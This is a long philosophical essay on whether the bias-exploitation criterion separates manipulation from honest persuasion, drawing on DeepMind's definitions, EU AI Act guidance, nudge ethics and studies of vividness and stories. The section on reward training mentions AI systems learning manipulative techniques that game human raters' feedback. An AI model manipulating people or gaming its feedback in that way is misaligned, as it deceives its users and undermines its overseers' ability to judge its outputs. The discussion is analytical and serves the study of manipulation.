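# Why "exploiting cognitive biases" does not separate manipulation from good communication

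## What the criterion says and where it is used

Most people condemn manipulation even when it involves neither force nor lies. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes it from honest argument, and regulators and AI developers now need a working answer too. Many of their definitions use the bias-exploitation criterion, under which an influence is manipulative if it works by exploiting cognitive biases or heuristics. Cognitive biases are predictable errors of human judgement, and heuristics are the mental shortcuts from which they arise. The objection to this criterion is that good teachers depend on the same shortcuts. A vivid example, a story, a helpful frame or a repeated point can persuade someone of a true claim through the same shortcuts that a con artist would use to persuade them of a false one.

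In medical screening for a rare disease, most people who test positive may not have the disease, a fact that many people find hard to accept. A doctor can explain it with figures alone. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test catches every case but also gives a positive result to 5% of healthy people, a person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill.

The doctor could instead tell the patient about Maria, who got the same letter last spring, wrote a will, barely slept for two weeks and then learned from a second test that she was healthy. The doctor might then ask the patient to picture a theatre with a thousand people in it, where one person is ill and about fifty others have received the same letter as Maria.

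Suppose Maria is real and her case is typical. Then both explanations are accurate and support the same conclusion. But the one that includes Maria persuades partly through a mental shortcut. A patient who remembers her may think false alarms are common simply because one comes to mind, and might think so whatever the true rate was. Is the doctor manipulating the patient?

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick judgement from limited information and is often accurate. For example, someone might judge how common something is by how easily cases come to mind. This usually works, because common things tend to be easier to recall. A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable error that arises when someone relies on a heuristic where it misleads. A patient whose neighbour ignored a positive result and died may decide that positive results nearly always mean disease, because the death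 is easier to remember than fifty uneventful false alarms.

Persuasion is a broader term. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, uses it for any influence on belief or action that the target could in theory resist, which excludes coercion. A friend who talks someone into taking the train instead of the car has persuaded them, whatever the method. The persuasion is rational if it works by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence, such as the fact that the train is faster. Most people would call it manipulation if the friend got the same result by hinting that everyone sneers at drivers. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists making someone fear their friends' scorn among ordinary cases of manipulation.

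A great deal of influence is neither argument nor threat. Calling all of it manipulation, and all manipulation wrong, would leave rational persuasion as the only legitimate way to influence anyone. Few people would accept that conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A definition of manipulation therefore needs a narrower criterion, and the use of cognitive biases looks like a good candidate.

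### Where the idea comes from

Starting in the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people depart from economists' model of rational choice in predictable ways. For instance, people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. They also tend to prefer a sure gain to a risky one, but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. This predictability matters for manipulation because someone who words a choice can often know in advance which way the wording will sway people.

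Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed "nudges", subtle and non-coercive changes to how a choice is presented, meant to get people to choose better. Some nudges only make information easier to follow, but others exploit heuristics and biases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that more patients agree to the operation when it is described this way. The well-meant use of biases was disputed before people worried about chatbots, and philosophers still have no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

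In an influential definition, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) describe manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions that works by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Biases fit this account well, because psychologists think that many of them come from fast, automatic processes that people cannot observe in themselves. The requirement that the influence be hidden fits ordinary usage less well, since people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulation, even though both are hard to miss.

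### A definition for AI outputs

El-Sayed and colleagues quote that 2019 definition and then write their own for the text that AI systems produce, leaving out both the intention and the hiddenness. On their account an output is manipulative if it meets three conditions together:

1. its manner makes it "likely to convince" users to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour;
2. it does this "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information";
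3. it does this in ways "likely to subvert or degrade" the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

The condition about convincing does not distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. It also appears word for word in the paper's definition of rationally persuasive outputs, and both of the doctor's explanations meet it.

The condition about biases joins two different things with an "or": misrepresentation, and exploiting biases and heuristics. Misrepresentation concerns the content of a message, and one can check for it by comparing the message with the facts. Maria's story passes if her case is real and typical. Exploiting biases and heuristics concerns how the message works. Including heuristics makes the condition broader, because a message can engage a heuristic without producing any error. If "exploiting" just means making use of something, the doctor exploits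 a heuristic. If it means taking unfair advantage, the doctor probably does not, but then one needs an account of what makes an advantage unfair, which the wording about biases does not provide.

The condition about degraded decision-making could supply it. A patient who hears about Maria and ends up with a belief closer to 2% has arguably reasoned better than before, so under the full definition the doctor does not seem to have manipulated the patient. This condition is also the hardest to check, because applying it requires some view of how the patient would have decided otherwise.

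In a footnote, El-Sayed and colleagues hold that rational persuasion has to take its audience into account. They say that arguments in technical terms the listener cannot understand do not count, and veer towards manipulation in disguise. A patient who does not know what a false-positive rate is may take from the doctor's figures only an impression of expertise. For that patient, the bare statistics could be the more suspect of the two explanations.

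The paper's abstract and its diagram of the forms of influence shorten the definition. In the abstract, manipulative AI relies on "taking advantage of cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information". In the diagram, manipulation is only "persuasion that exploits cognitive bias and heuristics", with deception included. Both leave out degraded decision-making, and what remains is roughly the bias-exploitation criterion. This may only be to save space. But El-Sayed and colleagues also suggest prompting language models to detect manipulation using their definition, and a model given a short version would not be told to consider what happened to the reader's judgement.

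El-Sayed and colleagues write that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation matters in theory but is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. The two are fairly easy to separate in that case, since the coach could drop the shaming and keep the evidence. They are harder to separate in the Maria example, because the sentences that make the false alarm vivid also tell the patient what a false alarm is. El-Sayed and colleagues concede something similar about how information is arranged. Any exchange has to arrange information somehow, whether or not it appeals to reason, and only some arrangements are manipulative, such as those that use biases to distract from the most relevant facts.

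*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on the 2024 one. This Google DeepMind paper sets out the methods behind the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 model card. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or depreciates a person's capacity to reason, which can happen "by exploiting cognitive heuristics or biases" or by misrepresenting information. Circumventing or depreciating reasoning is now what makes influence manipulative, and exploiting biases is one way to do it. This change matters less in the paper's measurements, because its studies, with 10,101 participants, use the frequency of "manipulative cues" in a model's messages as a proxy for harm to the reasoning process.

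### What European law adds

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that deploy subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause somebody significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The article does not mention cognitive biases.

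Biases come in with the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025. The Act has no definition of manipulative techniques, so the Commission offers a description: they are "typically designed to exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities, or situational factors". The word "typically" keeps this from being a test. All the conditions in the article still have to hold at once, and the distortion of behaviour has to be substantial and not a minor influence. (The guidelines do not bind anyone, as the Commission noted on publishing them in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025); authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.)

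Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. The European Commission describes persuasion as presenting arguments or information in a way that appeals to "reason and emotions", while explaining the system's objectives, giving relevant and accurate information and supporting the person's ability to evaluate it. A chatbot that told Maria's story could meet that description, but accuracy alone would not be enough. The guidelines cite a consumer-law ruling of the Court of Justice that accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. Recital 29 of the Act adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

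The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a company that trains its staff with simulated phishing messages, which exploit their cognitive biases without their awareness and so distort their behaviour for a while. The Commission accepts that such techniques may be purposefully manipulative but places them outside the ban because they serve training and cause no significant harm. A system can therefore covertly exploit biases without breaking any rule in Article 5. Exploiting biases helps to identify a technique as manipulative, but whether the technique is prohibited depends on its effects on people.

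That suits a regulator better than a laboratory. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, describes the ban's threshold as high and some of its elements as highly subjective. Akbulut and colleagues do not test for harmful outcomes alone, because the model's behaviour is what a developer can reliably observe before release, and because no ethical experiment could significantly harm volunteers to find out whether a model causes such harm.

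### From ratings to reward

Training creates an even stronger need for a mark that someone can check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an AI system writes answers and an overseer, who may be a person or a model, rates them. Developers fit a reward model to those ratings so that it can score new answers, then adjust the system over many rounds towards answers that score higher. To discourage a feature, they can subtract a penalty. In the simplest form, the reward for an answer is *r* − *λm*, where *r* is the score, *m* is 1 if the answer shows the feature and 0 if it does not, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. A person or a classifier has to fill in *m* for every answer, usually from the text alone. A rater can see a frightening anecdote in the text, but not the worse decision a reader makes, perhaps days later. El-Sayed and colleagues report that Jigsaw, a Google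 unit, has already built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation, and they suggest using such classifiers as reward models. They also warn that much manipulation works on raters unconsciously, so raters may miss it or even rate it favourably. The European Commission also notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they can "game" human feedback. A rater who checks each answer against a list of marks should be less exposed to such manipulation than one who only reports which answer seemed better.

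## The argument that engaging a heuristic is not yet manipulation

A rater who checks answers for the exploitation of biases first has to know what "exploiting" one means. The case against the bias-exploitation criterion turns on that word:

1. Under the criterion, an influence is manipulative if it works by exploiting cognitive biases or heuristics.
2. To exploit a heuristic is either to engage it, which just means making use of it, or to misuse it.
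3. Nearly all communication engages heuristics, including communication that nobody regards as manipulative.
4. So if "exploit" means "engage", nearly all communication counts as manipulation, which is absurd.
5. Nobody can tell misuse from ordinary use without already knowing which ways of influencing people are fair.
6. So if "exploit" means "misuse", the criterion presupposes the very distinction it should have drawn.
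7. On either reading, the criterion does not by itself separate manipulation from good communication.

Premise 3 is plausible because listeners have little time and can check very little for themselves. They believe speakers who have been right before, and they assume that whatever a speaker dwells on is important. Even a doctor who gives a patient only figures relies on the patient's habit of believing doctors. A formal proof might be an exception if the reader checks every line, though most readers don't.

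Some uses of heuristics are still wrong, because a speaker who cannot avoid engaging them can do so in order to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives a similar case. A man on his way to a job interview is in a subway car so crowded that he cannot help bumping into people, and he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. That bump was wrong even though some bumping was inevitable. The argument is only that engaging a heuristic is not what makes the influence wrong.

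A defender of the criterion would do better to attack premise 5 by saying that a speaker misuses a heuristic whenever its use leaves the listener with less accurate beliefs. That definition is not circular, since it mentions neither manipulation nor fairness. But it identifies misuse only by the accuracy of the resulting beliefs, so the reference to heuristics adds very little. A false conclusion would do the same damage if the listener reached it through a page of careful-looking statistics, and the definition allows a heuristic that leads to a true belief.

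Philosophers who write about nudges have run into the same problem. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, collects several definitions on which nudges work by "exploiting" or "tapping into" people's biases, and objects that such wording carries "normative baggage" because it implies that something is wrong while the two sides still disagree about whether the mental processes behind nudges are irrational. Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, prefers the less loaded word "harnessing". Douglas also separates two complaints that people often conflate: that an influence operates through an irrational process, and that it leaves the person reasoning less well than they otherwise would have. An influence can do the first without the second, for instance if the irrational process would have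 run anyway and the influence only changed which option it favoured. The bias-exploitation criterion tests for the first, but most of what people fear from manipulation seems to be the second.

The March 2026 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a similar dilemma for the popular idea that manipulation "bypasses reason". Taken literally, the phrase covers hypnosis and the mythical kind of subliminal advertising, but it leaves out guilt trips and peer pressure, whose targets still deliberate. If it means any non-rational influence, it also covers dressing up for an interview, asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour, and perhaps graphic warnings about smoking. Counting some appeals to emotion as rational avoids this problem, but then one has to say which appeals are manipulative, which is close to the original question.

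### Levy's claim that nudges give reasons

So far the argument allows that heuristics are a poor way to form beliefs, and that honest speakers rely on them only because they must. Neil Levy (2019) denies this in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*. He argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons. A reason is any consideration that counts for or against a belief or an action. A mechanism responds properly to a reason when it shifts the person's confidence or inclination as far as the reason warrants, whether or not the person notices. If that is how nudges work, Levy thinks, refusing to nudge people is what threatens their autonomy, because it deprives them of good reasons.

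Ballot order seems to count against this view. Candidates at the top of the list get slightly more votes, although the order is usually alphabetical or random and has nothing to do with their quality. In Australia, where voting is compulsory and voters must number every candidate, some people number the list from top to bottom. Australians call this the donkey vote, and by one estimate it makes up 0.7% of all votes, enough to decide some seats.

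Levy borrows his explanation from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. People often put an option first because they think well of it, so others learn to treat a prominent position as an implicit recommendation. Following recommendations is sensible, especially for someone who knows little about the options, and the ballot effect is strongest among poorly informed voters. On a ballot, though, nobody has recommended the candidate listed first, so the mechanism misfires. Levy argues that it is still a reasoning mechanism, just as someone who believes a newspaper's false report may have been reasoning well.

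Levy interprets a study of lung specialists in the same way. When the specialists read a description of a patient and had to decide whether to order a CT scan, 54% ordered one. When they were told instead that someone had already ordered the scan but it had not yet been done, only 29% cancelled it. The researchers blamed an irrational bias. Levy replies that another qualified person's decision is itself evidence about what the patient needs.

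On this account, an influence goes wrong when it gives people bad reasons. Levy accepts that people can nudge others with bad defaults or inappropriate frames, and he compares this to lying, which also does not bypass reasoning.

Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a Post-truth World*, defended an earlier and narrower version of the claim. It concerned "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to evidence, and which he treated as appeals to mechanisms that are part of our capacity to deliberate. Keeling, in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, answered that Levy had not shown that such nudges respect people's autonomy, and Levy rejected this objection in *Nudges to reason*. His argument does seem to have a gap, since liars also address their victims' capacity to reason but don't respect it.

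Parmer is sympathetic to Levy but worries about the word "misfire". A tobacco company can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy its cigarettes. Levy can say that the mechanism misfires here too, but he must then explain what it is for the mechanism to work properly, and he can't just say that it does so when the result is good. The standard description of these mechanisms as fast, effortless and mostly unconscious gives only their symptoms. Without an explanation of how they work properly, "misfire" has much the same problem as "misuse".

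Douglas doubts that people recognise recommendations. Someone who takes every receipt on the pavement as a hint to visit the shop that issued it might occasionally be right, because somebody did drop one for that purpose. But she would not be recognising a recommendation, since she reacts the same way to litter. Shoppers may be like her. Douglas cites a field experiment by Kroese and colleagues, in which placing food more prominently changed what people chose equally well whether or not the experimenters disclosed their motives. Only 3 of 91 participants correctly identified the nudge afterwards. This is some evidence for Douglas's view, but the disclosed motive was benevolent, and shoppers who learned that the shop wanted to get rid of old stock might have behaved differently.

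Douglas also suspects that Levy's defence applies too widely. Suppose the staff of a prison cafeteria want the prisoners to drink more water, so they spray a thirst-inducing hormone into the air, and it works best on the most dehydrated prisoners. The spray tracks the prisoners' reasons to drink about as well as a nudge tracks anyone's reasons. Levy's defence seems to imply that the staff are giving the prisoners reasons, yet most people would hesitate to say that the staff are treating them as rational agents.

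### Where shortcuts are accurate

The premise that engaging a heuristic need not produce an error does not depend on Levy's theory of reasons. Gigerenzer and others have argued for decades that one can judge a heuristic only in relation to the environment in which people use it. Parmer gives the example of tallying. A person choosing a flat this way adds a point for each good feature and subtracts one for each bad feature, regardless of how much each matters. Multiple regression, by contrast, is a statistical method that estimates from past cases how much weight each feature deserves. According to research that Parmer cites, tallying tends to improve relative to regression, and can outperform it, as the number of relevant features grows and as those features become more correlated. One likely reason is that weights estimated from limited data partly reflect chance, a source of error that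 tallying avoids because it does not estimate weights.

Researchers call this kind of fit ecological rationality. Douglas sets out the philosopher Andreas Schmidt's version, in which a decision is rational to the extent that the person's way of deciding reliably achieves her ends in that type of environment, given her psychology. Sticking with the default is ecologically rational in a pension scheme whose managers choose defaults in the members' interest, but probably not in a web shop that adds insurance to every order unless the customer objects.

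The same heuristic can be accurate in one environment and biased in another, so a list of heuristics cannot serve as a list of manipulative techniques. A speaker can improve the fit between heuristic and environment as well as worsen it. A doctor who asks a patient to picture a theatre full of people, instead of quoting percentages, is changing the patient's environment to suit the way the patient thinks.

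A weakness of the theory is that it is unclear how broadly to define a "type of environment". Taking whatever is at eye level serves people well in a cafeteria that puts its healthiest food there, but it may serve them badly across shops in general if managers arrange their shelves to save time on restocking. Douglas notes that whether the cafeteria customer decides rationally may depend on whether we describe the environment as that kind of cafeteria or as shops in general.

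Accuracy may not be enough either. Suppose better candidates really did tend to be listed first on the ballot, but voters did not know this. Parmer grants that picking the first name would still not be a good rule for them to reason with, because they would not consider a place on the list a reason to vote for anyone. Parmer also expects good reasoners to be able to drop a heuristic when they see a reason to, such as learning that whoever arranged the options did not have their interests in mind. Parmer knew of no study that had directly tested whether people who have been nudged can do this.

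### Manipulation that needs no bias

The bias-exploitation criterion also misses some manipulation, because some manipulators depend on their targets reasoning well. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a presidential candidate called Jones who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones regularly quotes Scripture in his speeches, although he is very sceptical that God exists. The voters sensibly infer from what they know that he shares their values, which gives them an apparent reason to support him. His plan would fail if they could not draw this inference.

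Jones does create a false impression, so a definition that also includes misrepresentation, like the one El-Sayed and colleagues proposed, might still apply to him. It is harder to apply to two of Gorin's other cases. In one, somebody plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and prepares by giving the victim sound arguments, sensible advice and easily checked truths. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the other, a candidate who cares only about global warming adopts whatever other policies are popular and argues well for them. Gorin stipulates that these policies also happen to be the right ones. Most of her voters oppose her environmental policies, which she begins to carry out once elected.

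Gorin thinks both of these people use good reasons to manipulate others, because they choose reasons for their effect and do not care whether those reasons are good. Some readers will prefer to say that the would-be liar was only preparing to manipulate someone, but it is harder to excuse the candidate.

Parmer also describes a grocer who puts high-profit, lower-quality snacks by the entrance and better ones, at about the same price, by the tills. Many customers take the first snack that seems good enough, which is a reasonable way to choose a snack, and they remain free to look further. This time the grocer relies on customers using a heuristic, but the heuristic is working normally.

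A speaker can also manipulate people by leaving things out. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna, who is discussing abortion with Bob and wants to persuade him of her pro-choice position. She knows some true facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of it. She thinks he would be mistaken to draw that conclusion, so she deliberately keeps the facts from him. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and sets five conditions for it:

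- the speaker is trying to persuade the listener of a thesis;
- she believes that the thesis is true and justified;
- she knows of something true that the listener might take as important evidence against it;
- she deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead the listener;
- the listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

A speaker who puts the best points first or runs out of time is not engaging in rational manipulation. Neither is a speaker whom the listener knows to be an advocate, such as a salesperson.

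Anna withholds the facts because she expects Bob to reason badly from them and wants to prevent that error. A rater who checked her words for exploited biases would find none, and might even credit her with avoiding one.

Breakey discusses Stephen John's (2018) argument that scientists who speak to the public about climate change need not be open about how science works. John thinks laypeople have an idealised picture of science, so they wrongly begin to doubt scientists' conclusions when they learn that researchers sometimes leave out data sets, which he considers a proper part of scientific method. His example is the "climategate" controversy over emails taken from climate researchers. Breakey objects that hiding such practices for people's own good treats their beliefs as instruments. Beliefs that depend on missing evidence are also fragile, and people who discover the omission will probably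 trust the scientists less. Climategate seems to support Breakey here, since the emails did come out.

Nagging and emotional blackmail work by pressure, which doesn't require a bias. A friend who threatens to sulk makes refusing more unpleasant, so giving in can be reasonable. The philosopher Robert Noggle has suggested that such pressure works through weakness of will, meaning that the target acts against her own better judgement. That would be a kind of mistake, but not the predictable error of a heuristic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether the suggestion will prove convincing.

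### Symmetric devices

Quoting Scripture would probably have helped Jones with these voters even if his policies had been terrible for them. It may therefore be more useful to ask whether a device would have worked equally well for a falsehood than whether it engages a heuristic. A device is symmetric if it raises belief in a false claim as much as in a true one, and usefully asymmetric to the extent that it helps true claims more.

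Suppose a speaker uses a device for many claims, a share *p* of which are true. The device raises listeners' belief by *a* points when the claim is true and by *b* points when it is false. On average, it moves listeners towards the truth if *pa* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). For a symmetric device, *a* equals *b*, so the threshold is one half and the device helps only if the speaker is right more often than wrong. If the device instead adds 30 points to true claims and 5 to false ones, the threshold falls to one in seven. An asymmetric device like this therefore gives listeners some protection from an unreliable speaker that a symmetric one does not.

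Maria's story and the picture of the theatre both engage a heuristic by making false alarms easier to imagine, but the story could more easily be adapted to support a false conclusion. A doctor who wanted the patient to believe that a positive result nearly always means disease could tell an equally true story about someone who ignored the letter and died. To support that conclusion with the theatre, the doctor would have to change the number of people in it who are ill or who received the letter, and anyone who knew the real rates could spot the change.

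Explicit argument can also be symmetric. A determined speaker can find a few facts to support almost any thesis, so a one-sided selection of evidence like Anna's may persuade people of a false thesis nearly as well as of a true one.

Symmetry also depends on the setting. When officials draw the ballot order by lot, the top place helps the worst candidate as much as the best. When a competent adviser lists the most suitable pension plan first, the same readiness to take the first option leads people to a good plan. Perhaps the most useful point to keep from Levy's account is that a prominent position is a reason to choose something if it tends to go with quality, a connection that drawing lots breaks.

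An experimenter can measure symmetry by attaching the same device to true and false claims and comparing the effects, without settling what the speaker intended or which mental mechanism was responsible. But symmetry cannot define manipulation. A pleasant voice is probably symmetric, and hardly anyone objects to one. The thirst hormone is asymmetric in the relevant sense, because it works best on the prisoners who most need water, but spraying it still seems wrong.

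### The criterion as a warning sign

Defenders of the criterion can answer that it was never a strict test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two views that would support this answer. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book develops this idea by treating manipulation as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. Cohen's features include exploiting the target's psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, and unwanted effects on the target. An influence with many of these features to a high degree is a clear case of manipulation, but the concept has no sharp boundary.

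This is probably the best defence. It fits how people talk, and counterexamples like nagging don't refute it, since a case of manipulation can lack one of the features. On this view, the doctor's use of Maria's story might count slightly towards manipulation, while the doctor's openness and the patient's better understanding would count against it.

But anyone who offers this defence accepts the conclusion of the numbered argument. Someone who applies the cluster view has to weigh the other features too, and in the doctor's case those features determine whether the doctor manipulates. The dilemma over "exploit" also recurs for one of the features, because its description contains the word.

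A more modest defence treats the use of biases as a warning sign, which is roughly how the European Commission's word "typically" presents it. Such a sign is useful to the extent that it appears more often in manipulative messages than in honest ones. Suppose that 5% of messages are manipulative, and that vivid stories appear in 80% of those and in 60% of the honest ones. A message with a vivid story then has about a 6.6% chance of being manipulative, barely above the original 5%. If an invented deadline appears in 80% of manipulative messages but only 2% of honest ones, it raises the chance to about 68%. These figures are made up, but any proposed warning sign is informative only if honest speakers seldom need the device.

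## Vivid examples and stories

In their widely used definition, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross describe vivid information as "likely to attract and hold our attention and to excite the imagination" because it is emotionally interesting, concrete, and close to the audience in time or space (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Maria's story has all these qualities, and so would the story of the neighbour who ignored a positive result and died.

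### How one case changes an estimate

A concrete case gets people's attention. A patient who is only half listening to the percentages may look up when the doctor mentions Maria's will. People tend to remember what held their attention, so a week later the patient recalls Maria more easily than the 5%. If the patient then wonders how often positive results are wrong, false alarms can seem common because Maria comes to mind so easily. Psychologists call this way of judging frequency the availability heuristic.

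In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman used lists of names to show that people judge things to be more common when examples are easier to recall. Some people heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard a list with the sexes reversed. Listeners recalled more of the famous names, and 80 out of 99 wrongly judged that the sex with the famous names was more numerous, even though nobody had told them anything false.

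How easily people recall examples seems to affect their judgments, apart from how many they recall. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people for either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those asked for twelve had more evidence of being assertive but rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because the last few examples were hard to find.

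People often fail to correct for the influence of a vivid example, even when they know how typical it is. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett showed people a filmed interview with a prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal. They told some viewers that the guard was typical of the prison's staff and others that he was very unusual. Viewers who saw the humane guard then thought better of prison guards in general than those who saw the brutal one, and being told whether the guard was typical made little difference.

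That experiment suggests that a short disclaimer does not make an odd example harmless, and that the responsibility for choosing a fair example falls mostly on the speaker.

### What a story adds

A story connects events as causes and effects, and people find connected events easier to believe. In Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), mock jurors all received the same evidence about a murder trial. When the prosecution's evidence came in the order of the events and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% of jurors voted to convict. When the defence had the story order instead, 31% did. Story order helped whichever side had it, so in this experiment it was close to a symmetric device.

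Stories can also absorb people. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this "transportation" and describe it as a merging of attention, imagery and feeling. They propose that it persuades in three ways: absorbed readers argue with the story less, feel the events more like personal experience, and grow attached to the characters, whose beliefs then carry more weight. Green and Appel (2024) also list reduced resistance to persuasion among the processes that may follow from absorption.

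In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. Their ratings of statements such as "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended" measured how absorbed they were. The more absorbed half thought such stabbings were more frequent, scoring 11.4 on an index that combined two eight-option questions, against 10.3 for the other half. They were also more inclined to restrict psychiatric patients' freedom, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Half the students believed they were reading a newspaper report and half a piece of magazine fiction, and the label mostly made no difference to their beliefs.

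Absorption scores alone cannot show that absorption changed anyone's mind, because people who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose opinions they had recorded weeks earlier, and those opinions did not predict absorption. In their last experiment, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption in a different story, and readers' beliefs matched the story less closely.

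Their evidence on arguing back is more ambiguous. In the second experiment, 69 students went back over the murder story and circled any "false notes", parts that did not ring true. Less absorbed readers circled about ten on average, and more absorbed readers about four. This fits the idea that absorption makes people less critical, but the story was adapted from a true account, so perhaps the absorbed readers were right to circle fewer.

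The true account came from *How We Die*, in which the physician Sherwin Nuland used the murder to explain what happens physically when someone dies, not to persuade anyone that shopping centres are dangerous. A story can therefore push people towards a general belief even if the writer doesn't intend it and every sentence is true. Whether this one pushed readers away from the truth is harder to say, because Green and Brock compared absorbed readers with less absorbed ones and did not check either group's beliefs against crime figures.

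Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to judge hypothetical companies after seeing one analyst's positive or negative recommendation, sometimes with a short story that pointed the same way. Participants then learned whether the information was about the company they were judging or an unrelated one. If it was about an unrelated company, any effect on their estimates was an error. A recommendation alone still moved their estimates by about 1 percentage point, and one with a story moved them by 4.2.

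Four points is a small effect, but the correct effect was zero. Participants were also more confident after irrelevant stories than after irrelevant recommendations, despite being further from the right answer. About a third of the average effect appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them. The extra effect disappeared when Musolff and colleagues used more neutral stories, so the praise or blame in a story may have a more lasting influence than the concrete detail. A teacher who wants to be easy to correct could therefore choose more neutral stories, though this helps little with a subject like false alarms, where the story is about something going badly.

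### Weaker than most people assume

The overall evidence that vivid messages persuade better than dull ones is weaker than these experiments suggest. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". In later experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but the messages did not change their attitudes any more than plain ones did, which suggests that the effect was partly an illusion.

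Blondé and Girandola disagree with the gloomier reading. Their meta-analysis of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants found that vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and intentions by 0.39. These effects are small to medium, and the estimates may be too high because the meta-analysis had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without the figures needed to calculate its size. Results also varied a good deal between experiments. Some testimonials had very large effects, while one comparison of photographs with scientific diagrams found a difference close to zero, slightly favouring the diagrams.

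Vividness can even backfire. Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, presented messages on two social issues as if by accident, so that people had no particular reason to listen. Under those conditions, the vivid versions were less memorable and less persuasive. The colourful language and picturesque examples seem to have interfered with the message.

The best-known example of a vivid case moving people is the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one specific person in need than to a larger number described by statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people on a university campus five dollars to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some letters gave figures, such as the three million Zambians facing hunger. Others showed a picture of Rokia,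 a seven-year-old girl in Mali who was "desperately poor". People who got the letter about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, while those who got the figures gave $1.17.

Small and colleagues also gave people a brief lesson explaining that specific people provoke stronger reactions than statistics do. After the lesson, donations for Rokia fell to $1.36, while donations in response to the figures stayed about the same, at $1.26. In another experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's letter reduced the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. More information and reflection made people more consistent by making them give less.

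It isn't obvious that people who gave more to Rokia made a mistake. Small and colleagues say that there is no correct amount to give, so the bias lies only in treating similar needs differently. They suggest that appeals built around one child could be a second-best solution, since people might give less overall without them. Rokia's letter would still be manipulative under the bias-exploitation criterion, because it works through an inconsistency in how people respond. A better complaint may be that the letter promised that any donation would go to Rokia, when the money went to Save the Children. The same promise would have been just as inaccurate in a dull letter.

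The effect itself now looks doubtful. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry, part of a public record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and classes it as failed. They found no support for the effect, and their estimate of its size was zero to three decimal places. Their participants made hypothetical donations, while those in the original experiments gave up real dollars, so the two are not a perfect match. But Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results had already found only a very weak correlation, of 0.05, and when Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies with a correction for publication bias, almost nothing remained. (Publication bias is the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones.)

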